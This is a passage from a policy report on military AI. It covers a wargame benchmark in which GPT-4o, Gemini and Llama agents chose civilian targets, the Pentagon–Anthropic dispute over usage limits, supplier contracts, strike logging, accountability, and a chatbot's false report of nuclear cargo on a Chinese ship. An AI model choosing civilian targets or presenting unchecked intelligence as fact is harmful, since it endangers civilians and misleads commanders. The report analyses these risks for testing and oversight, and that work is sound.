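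*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) offers one way to test how models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as agents in 90 multi-turn simulated crises across three regions. The benchmark records how often a model picks civilian targets, how often it picks targets with both civilian and military uses, and how many simulated civilian casualties it accepts.

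All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value of the models' strikes also rose, from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

These models are now old, had no human reviewer and had not been adapted for military use, so the rates don't predict how current products behave in a headquarters. Two other findings matter more for testing. Testers need to run whole scenarios, because a test made up of single questions would have missed the rise over time. The models also differed nearly fourfold, so a force that replaces one supplier's model with another's should expect to repeat its tests, even if the screen looks the same to users. The sample is small for certifying a model. If the 90 simulations were split evenly, each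 model had 30, and a model with no breaches in 30 simulations could still plausibly have a breach rate of 10 percent.

### Speed, assurance and the test office

The case for speed is strong where the threat changes quickly. Hegseth said in September that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports. He pointed to Ukraine, where forces have to adapt their systems as the battlefield changes. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new AI policy can be out of date within six months. Test results can go out of date just as quickly, because a drone detector that passes a year of tests may face drones that didn't exist when the tests began.

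Fast testing requires more testers, though, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

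Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, decides what data the services must collect after fielding, and directs the retesting of new versions. But it approves test plans only for major programmes and others the Pentagon places under its oversight. The directive requires the services to test the rest however they buy them, including through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster procedure meant to produce a usable new release at least once a year. For a targeting tool bought this way, the service that wants the tool may also be the only one that tests it.

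No one has published a measurement of how the cuts have affected AI testing. Some of the lost work may have been redundant, and automated tools can now run comparisons that once needed a team. But frequent updates require more tests and more judgements about whether a change is substantial, and 46 people can do only a limited number of these. Vincent's list of milestones for the new Autonomous Warfare Command up to October 2027 includes no tests or safety reviews.

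The Pentagon also plans to use combat results to help decide which autonomous systems to expand. Combat can reveal things that a test range cannot, such as how an enemy reacts, but it is a bad place to measure error rates because often nobody learns what the weapon hit. The directive requires the second senior review before operational use but not before tests or experiments. A service could call a weapon's first battle an experiment to avoid that review, even though people near the target would face the same danger as in operational use.

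A better compromise is to widen a system's approval as evidence accumulates. After 300 daytime desert trials without a failure, a force could use the system in those conditions with a person confirming each target, accepting that the failure rate might be as high as 1 percent. Further trials could extend the approval to night, fog and towns, but only a much longer record would justify removing the human confirmation. The counter-drone memorandum's temporary approvals could work this way if each one stated the conditions tested, the number of trials and an expiry date. The contract would also have to let the force test each new version and keep using the old one until testing is finished, because a supplier that updates its model whenever it likes will not otherwise agree to this.

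## Writing contracts with AI suppliers

A force can use many safeguards, such as keeping an old version of a model, only if its contract allows them. The strongest language models come from private companies, which sell them to all kinds of customers under a usage policy, a list of things the customer agrees not to do. Unlike a rifle maker, an AI company still affects how the buyer can use its product long after the sale, because it trains the model to decline some requests, decides when to replace it and often knows best how it fails.

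Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that four American companies signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each. Much of what the public knows about such an arrangement comes from a lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude for national security work.

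### Terms to settle before signing

The contract should list permitted uses as tasks. For example, if a headquarters wants a model to summarise intelligence reports and suggest which buildings deserve a closer look, the contract can say that the model may do both but may not send coordinates to a weapon. This is clearer than a ban on "autonomous weapons", because people disagree about what that term covers. The contract should also name someone on the buyer's side who can settle doubtful cases at any hour.

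Where a model runs largely determines who can change it or switch it off. A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it overnight. Claude Gov ran on systems that Anthropic couldn't access, so the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. An update meant replacing the whole model. The buyer still needs notice of each replacement, perhaps 60 days, to test it. The January strategy's 30-day deadline makes this harder, especially since the ability to meet it is a main criterion for choosing models.

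The buyer also needs logs of the question, the answer and the model version, or nobody can investigate a bad recommendation. Anthropic couldn't see what Pentagon users typed into Claude. This protected secrets, but it meant the people best placed to fix a fault might never hear of it. A contract can require the buyer to report such faults with the secret details changed.

Data rights cover whether the supplier may train on the headquarters' reports and who owns the analysts' corrections. If analysts have corrected 10,000 summaries and the supplier keeps the corrections, the next supplier has to start again. The buyer's own testers also need access. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it, without supervision from Anthropic.

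Finally, the contract has to cover what happens if the supplier leaves. If 12 tools depend on one model and a team needs three weeks to adapt and retest each tool with a replacement, one team would need 252 days and two teams would need 126. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which in this example would be enough time for two teams but not for one.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

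American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that offers commercial models to the department's whole workforce. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January Hegseth issued a Department of War strategy that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

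Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law didn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two episodes made officials doubt the company. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown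 With Anthropic* (2026). The government's evidence doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than a danger to national security.

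Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that the technology could not safely and reliably support some uses. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

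He formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing new contract terms, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed. American forces still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

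### Two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

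| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

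In the California case, Michael told the court in March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

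In Washington, two of the three judges accepted a broader idea of risk. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company that trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating it, however noble the company's intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California order describes a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and reports that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve it.

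The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The two laws differ enough for both rulings to stand, but differences in wording do not explain why the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's reasons for acting.

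### The position in December 2026

The FASCSA designation is still in force, as far as public reports show. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, the latest step reported in the press. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the designation remains in force, contractors have to keep Anthropic's products out of their Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to also look for indirect uses, such as a program that relies on Claude without advertising it.

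Michael said on television on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", which doesn't rule out other uses. He also said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState, which broadly sides with the Pentagon, lists it among the uses the company has permitted. Michael may have had different terms in mind, but outsiders can't check without seeing the contract.

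The terms other suppliers accepted are also hard to establish. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to provide models and services for classified systems, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. Contracts signed since July should contain the "any lawful use" clause if officials met the deadline, but they could still include technical safeguards. OpenAI announced a deal as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and in a leaked memo Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, so the memo is poor evidence of how well the safeguard works.

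### Who should set the limits

The first argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or refuse to fund it, but the public has no similar control over a company's usage policy. If each supplier sets its own limits, a headquarters using models from five suppliers has to follow five company policies as well as the law.

Armed forces also need tools that work when troops are in danger. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A ship's operator with 17 seconds to stop a missile has no time to ask a company for an exception. Michael argues that the problem extends to contractors, because a firm that builds weapons can't rely on a tool whose terms forbid that work.

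This argument is strong against a supplier that can intervene during an operation, but weaker against a copy of the model that runs on government computers, as Claude Gov did. The copy might still refuse lawful requests because of its training, but testers can measure how often it does, as they would for any other failure. A contract could set a maximum refusal rate and let the buyer reject any model that exceeds it.

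Part of Anthropic's case is that a developer sees how its model behaves for many customers and may know about failures that a buyer's tests miss. But the buyer knows the mission better, and a developer can be too cautious. The argument is therefore a better reason to require developers to disclose failures and test results than to give them a veto. The officials who review autonomous weapons could then judge the evidence for themselves.

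The surveillance argument is different because it gets stronger as software improves. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone location records. Ten analysts might use them to track a hundred people, while a model might track a million. Legislators may never have considered whether to allow tracking on that scale, because it wasn't possible. A supplier's refusal helps for a while, but the agency can turn to another, so only Congress can settle the matter.

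What counts as lawful can also change after a supplier signs. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress, because the directive is department policy. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore also accepts whatever later rules allow. As a compromise, the contract could allow uses permitted by the rules in force on the day of signing and be renegotiated if those rules become looser. For autonomous weapons, it could restrict use until the model passes an agreed test.

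Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whether the government should also punish a company for refusing its terms is a harder question. Penalties might deter suppliers from raising objections once a force depends on them. But 17 former national security officials warned in October that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a supply-risk designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their further warning that by excluding Anthropic, the government could lose access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses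 in software.

### The NSPM-11 clauses

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, turns some of these concerns into contract terms. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, agencies must use clauses that ensure no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers would still have that capability even if it promised never to switch the model off, so the agency probably needs a copy on computers that it controls.

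It is less clear whether a refusal trained into the model before delivery "prevents use". Under Katsas's reading of FASCSA, such training can count as manipulation, so a careful supplier would ask for a definition. The clause also has a drawback, because a supplier that discovers its latest model misidentifies clinics as barracks can't withdraw the model itself. The contract should therefore require the supplier to warn the buyer within hours, and the buyer should have an officer on duty who can switch the model off.

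Agencies may use the clause on companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies to terminate a contract for default, if the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no such failure. Default would be hard to justify against a company that openly refused a term before signing, because it hasn't broken a contract. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and Lin's ruling suggests that an agency would have a weak legal case for ending a contract over a company's public criticism.

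### Several suppliers, and buyers abroad

Both NSPM-11 and the January strategy favour using several suppliers. The strategy requires systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help. Being able to switch suppliers gives a force more bargaining power and a fallback. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a year, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent. The risk is higher if both rely on the same cloud company.

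A second supplier also has to be ready to take over, so its models need testing too. If each supplier releases four models a year, testers have eight to check instead of four. A headquarters can find out whether its fallback works by switching to it for a day every few months. If staff won't risk the switch, the headquarters still depends on one supplier. The Pentagon may also have replaced one kind of dependence with another, since Palantir alone supplies the platform for Maven.

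Britain puts more of the limits in the buyer's own rules. JSP 936 and the wider policy on human involvement would meet some of a supplier's concern about autonomous weapons without giving the supplier a veto over operations. But ministers can change a policy, so the supplier might still want it written into the contract. JSP 936 is also a defence ministry document, so it wouldn't settle a dispute over surveillance by other agencies.

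A buyer outside the United States has another reason to keep a working copy and a second supplier. On 12 June the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and it lifted them 18 days later. Even a foreign headquarters with an excellent contract could have faced this restriction.

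## Recording, investigating and answering for what happens in use

A contract can give a headquarters the right to keep logs of an AI system, but someone still has to decide what to record. A good log lets someone who wasn't involved in a decision reconstruct it months later without relying on anyone's memory. Military Times reports that on 12 March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. Staff with complete records could answer that question in minutes.

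### What to record

Here is an invented record of one recommended strike:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 03:12: software labels building 417 an arms store, with a score of 94 percent, and recommends a strike |
| Model | Version 6.2, installed nine days earlier |
| Input data and age | Satellite image, 41 days; intercepted call, two days; database entry, last confirmed six years ago |
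| What the analyst saw | Label, score and image together; dates visible only after a click, which she didn't make |
| Time spent | File open for 220 seconds, image on screen for 25 |
| Changes | Planner replaced the suggested bomb with a smaller one |
| Decision | Commander approved at 03:31, after the legal adviser asked about the call |
| Outcome | Strike at 05:50; images at 07:10 show burnt flour sacks; a hospital reports two wounded bakery workers |

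The software should record most of this automatically, because a tired analyst will write "image reviewed" whether she looked for two seconds or two minutes. The record should separate the time the file was open from the time the image was on screen. The headquarters needs the same record for recommendations that people rejected, or it can't work out how many errors its reviewers catch.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing in September that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs. A headquarters should therefore keep the exact image and database entry rather than links to them, since someone may correct the entry after the strike. It should also keep a working copy of the model so that investigators can run the case again. A language model may give a different answer each time, so investigators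 also need the original answer. An explanation generated by the model afterwards is a poor substitute for these records, because it can be plausible but have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

Limited storage rarely justifies leaving things out of the records. If each of 1,000 daily recommendations comes with 200 megabytes of images and text, a year's records take up 73 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Complete drone video would take far more, so a headquarters might keep only the minutes that analysts watched. It should keep the records for years, since an analyst noticed the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. Nobody in the targeting cell should be able to edit them. Only a few people should have access, because an enemy could use the records to learn how to fool the software.

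### Five procedures for a unit

Australia's defence department published principles for military AI in March 2026 but no standard for commanders who have to act on a recommendation from software. An article in The Cove suggests five procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise. They are one author's proposals rather than policy.

- *Call and response*: the operator reads out the recommendation, its score, the model and any doubt about where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
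- *Flags*: a flag on doubtful data changes the paperwork and can trigger a later review.
- *A second authority*: another officer must also agree if the expected civilian harm is above a set level, or if a partner country supplied the recommendation.
- *A legal script*: the legal adviser asks five questions. One is whether the unit could establish that the target is lawful without the AI. The last is what the adviser would ask with ten more seconds.
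- *A review after the strike*: the unit records the model, the score and the checks it made, and higher headquarters combines these records and sends the lessons to doctrine writers.

The call and response is quick and leaves a record of what the commander heard, though people can repeat "point nine four" without thinking about it. The legal script is harder to use quickly. In the article's example, the adviser has 30 seconds, or six seconds per question. That is enough time to ask whether the evidence holds up without the AI but too little to check, so a unit would have to prepare the answers while it is still following the target.

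The second authority could catch the most errors, provided this officer looks at the evidence instead of the first officer's summary. The article lets each unit set the threshold and the longest delay it will accept. That makes a trial easy to start, but two neighbouring units could have very different safeguards. Once there are results to compare, a higher headquarters should set minimum safeguards for both.

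### After a suspected failure

Suppose the hospital's report about the bakery workers arrives at 09:00. The headquarters should then take five steps:

1. *Stop or restrict use.* The duty officer suspends recommendations for warehouses, but might keep those for radar sites. If nobody can tell how far the problem extends, the officer suspends them all. This shouldn't require permission from the commander whose operation it will delay.
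2. *Preserve the evidence.* Staff copy the log, the model, the database, the video and the cell's messages, and tell the supplier not to update anything.
3. *Trace the cause.* Investigators from outside the cell check the data, the model, the interface and people's judgement.
4. *Correct it.* The headquarters fixes the cause and looks for other targets with the same problem.
5. *Inform other units.* A short warning goes out the same day, before anyone knows the full cause.

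Investigators can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could replace the six-year-old database entry with a correct one and run the model again. If the score falls from 94 to 40 percent, the model worked properly but had bad data. If the score stays above 90, the model is faulty too.

Investigators then show the original screen to 20 analysts who don't know the outcome, and 16 approve the target. When another 20 analysts see the same screen with the dates displayed, only five approve. Hiding the dates was therefore a serious design mistake, and retraining the original analyst would do little to prevent another mistaken approval. If 18 of the first 20 had rejected the target, her own judgement would be the more likely cause.

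Correcting one database entry protects only the building it describes. If 140 of the headquarters' 3,000 targets depend on entries of a similar age, checking them at 20 minutes each takes about 47 hours, or one shift for six people.

People will report near misses only if doing so doesn't ruin their careers. Civil aviation often protects staff who report honest mistakes, and a military force could do the same without protecting recklessness or crimes. Investigators also need to resist the easy finding that the analyst was at fault, which suits both the supplier and the headquarters because the tool stays in use.

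A force that investigates only the strikes people complain about will miss errors in places without journalists or telephones. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked at the September hearing to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon could start by investigating a random sample. If investigators examined 100 strikes and found that five had hit the wrong target, the true rate would probably be between 2 and 11 percent. That would be precise enough to show whether a claimed error rate of one in a thousand was badly wrong.

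### Who answers for a spread-out mistake

In law, command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent breaches of the law of war and to act against those who commit them. Commanders can be liable if they had information that should have warned them of a coming breach and didn't take the feasible steps to stop it. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but recognises a similar rule.

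This rule doesn't fit the bakery strike well, because software isn't a subordinate and an analyst who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed a crime. The commander still answers for her own decision, including whether she took feasible precautions to verify the target.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that using AI in value judgements could create an "accountability gap", in which legal and moral responsibility don't coincide. They are particularly worried about AI agents, because complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. Accountability has long deterred people from harmful acts, but it makes little sense to hold a machine responsible.

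In the bakery case, though, several people may share responsibility. Perhaps the supplier knew that the model relied heavily on old entries and told nobody. The testers may never have tried it with outdated data. The analyst looked at the image for 25 seconds, possibly because the commander had asked for 200 targets that night. Each can fairly answer for their own part, even if no part amounts to a crime.

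Harmful strikes that go unpunished are an old problem. The Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken 2021 Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians. AI makes the problem worse by adding companies and people to each decision, so everyone can assume someone else made the necessary checks. Before a system enters use, an institution can reduce this problem by writing down who is responsible for each check.

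A responsibility gap is more plausible when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have found, because there may be nobody to blame. But the state can still investigate, admit the mistake, compensate victims' families and change the system without first finding a guilty individual.

Suppliers can be hard to sue successfully. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, American law has generally protected a contractor from lawsuits over a military design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A force should therefore get those warnings in writing and pass them to the people who use the system.

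Once a headquarters has received the notice about old warehouse entries, a commander who keeps using the tool unchanged will struggle to claim that the next such strike was unforeseeable. Some headquarters might prefer not to know, so the sender should require each recipient to confirm that they have read the notice.

### The inspector general's review

The outcome is the hardest part of a record to fill in. Someone has to find out what happened to the people near the target, and the Pentagon has lost many of the staff who did this work. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), examined how well the department carried out its 2022 plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan, which wasn't about AI, had 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025.

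By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed large cuts to the programme. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision, but parts of the department had stopped work anyway. None of the objectives was complete by the deadline.

- *Staff*: at least 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people. Many of those they did hire then left or moved to other jobs. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate, lost large numbers of staff and leaders.
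- *Data*: the Army stopped funding a platform for standard incident reports after completing three of its five development stages. The centre needed the platform for three of its nine legal purposes.
- *Steering committee*: senior officials met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024, and had not met again by September 2025. They took until December 2024 to name the offices responsible for each action, and tracked progress through self-reports that one official called incomplete and inaccurate.

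The Army also halted funding for instructors who teach red teaming. In red teaming, independent staff challenge a plan, partly to avoid mistaken targets. Joint Staff and command officials warned the inspectors that such cuts endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that striking the wrong target wastes munitions.

The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the inspectors, offered no further evidence. The under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. By contrast, The Intercept (2026) quotes the centre's former chief of harm assessments calling the review a "whitewash". It also reports that, on the day the review came out, the top commander in the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned platform could have helped corroborate such reports.

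The Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren cite reports that about 90 percent of the civilian-harm mission has been cut. The centre and the Pentagon's civilian-harm instruction still exist because, as Just Security explains, only Congress can abolish them. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. A major war began in the same period, so the death toll alone doesn't show how many people the programme would have saved. The inspectors' evidence better supports the narrower claim that the Pentagon let its ability to find out about civilian harm decline.

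### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could require better records through the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it as largely supportive of military AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, but much more detailed about human control than the present directive. The House began with a subcommittee text in May, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

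| | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; operators can supervise, intervene, end an action or take manual control | Pentagon sets requirements for human involvement |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | Pentagon sets requirements for auditability |
| Incidents | Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Programme to report, track, analyse and fix incidents and vulnerabilities |
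| Scope | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Autonomous weapons, and AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force |

The Senate bill gives the Pentagon less room to choose weak safeguards. The House bill's scope is clearer because its wording plainly covers software such as Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would be a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Combining the Senate's detail with the House's scope would be better than either bill alone.

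A learned model has no list of rules to record, so a supplier might respond to the requirement to record "logic" with a generated explanation. Requiring the Pentagon to keep enough information to run the case again would be more useful.

The incident repository could be the most valuable provision, because near misses are far more common than disasters and people can learn from them with less harm. Its value will depend on whether units have to report, whether other units can read the warnings, and whether Congress can see the totals.

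The Senate bill also orders a study of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills" and bans AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress would also have to fund this work.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats opposed both versions because of the Iran war, Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Staff from the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise. It could appear within days, Eastland reported on 4 December in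 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nobody had yet reported whether the provisions on human judgement and records would survive.

If the bill isn't enacted by 3 January 2027, it expires and the new Congress starts again. The provisions would then have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate's AI text is based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

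### What legislators can find out

The Pentagon has to send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but it doesn't have to say whether AI contributed to them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that this be required. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little, since Maven is now so widely used that the answer might nearly always be yes. The report should state which step the software performed, what went wrong there and whether a reviewer had a chance to notice the problem.

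Congress can refuse money, change the law and compel testimony, but the majority party largely controls its investigations, and the minority often has to rely on letters. The Democrats who wrote about Minab in March were in the minority, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony and a revived investigations subcommittee.

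Germany gives its parliamentary minority more power. The constitution lets the Bundestag's defence committee act as a committee of inquiry, and obliges it to investigate a matter if a quarter of its members ask. It did so after a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed about 100 people, many of them civilians. A German colonel had ordered the strike on two stolen fuel tankers. The inquiry took nearly two years, and the parties still disagreed about its conclusions. The committee can also hear evidence in secret, so the public may not learn much from an inquiry.

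The Kunduz strike didn't depend on AI, and the committee could question the colonel about what he had believed and why. A similar committee investigating a strike that software recommended would also need the model and data as they were at the time, which it could get only if someone had kept them.

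## Using AI in intelligence assessment and advice to leaders

When a leader acts on a mistaken assessment, investigators may have only a one-page summary to start from, whereas after a mistaken strike they can start from the place it hit. Several people and programs will have rewritten the summary before it reached the leader, and each rewrite can remove a source, a doubt or a colleague's objection.

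### From a source to a head of government

Suppose a port clerk tells an embassy officer that, according to his cousin, landing craft might leave next week if fuel arrives. An agency also intercepts a call in which another man repeats the clerk's story. The information then passes through five stages:

1. *Translation and summary.* A language model turns the clerk's remark into "landing craft will leave next week". This leaves out the "might", the fuel and the cousin.
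2. *Analysis.* An analyst has a model search 400 reports for signs of a landing. It finds three, two of which go back to the clerk, and drafts an assessment that cites "multiple sources".
3. *Review.* An analyst at another agency objects that satellite images show no fuel deliveries. The editor puts her objection in a footnote.
4. *Briefing.* A model shortens the assessment to one page and drops the footnote.
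5. *Advice.* The head of government asks a chatbot how to respond to the landing. The question assumes that there will be one, so the answer probably will too.

Human staffs lose qualifications in the same way, but their hesitant wording sometimes warns readers that the author was unsure.

Each handover needs its own safeguard:

| Handover | Safeguard | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Source to analyst | A link from each claim to the original passage, with a note of who told whom | Open a sample of links and count those that don't support the claim |
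| Analyst to reviewer | A stated probability and, separately, the strength of the evidence | Compare past probabilities with what happened |
| Reviewer to briefer | An independent analyst, whose disagreement stays in the main text | Count how often she disagrees, and how often the briefing mentions it |
| Briefer to leader | A label on machine-written sentences that shows whether a person compared them with the sources | Plant an error in an exercise and see who notices |

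A link to a whole document isn't enough to verify a claim, because a model can cite a real report that doesn't support it. Checking 40 claims at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which is too long for every routine summary but reasonable before a military operation. The independent analyst should read the original reports before the model's draft, just as an analyst reviewing video should watch it before seeing the model's label.

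The label also has to be specific, because "AI-assisted" could mean that a model fixed the spelling or that it reached the main conclusion. The 2024 framework required a warning only for reports based solely on AI output, which left out most reports that people and models write together.

### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report produced with the help of AI had circulated across the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

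An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence report.

Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

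Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got its information. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both the secret and the public material, while The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that the chatbot combined the two. The analyst could have checked the answer against material they had supplied, but may never have seen material the chatbot found itself. The Indian Express also reports that more experienced analysts caught the error, but nobody has explained whether they were following a routine procedure or just happened to be suspicious.

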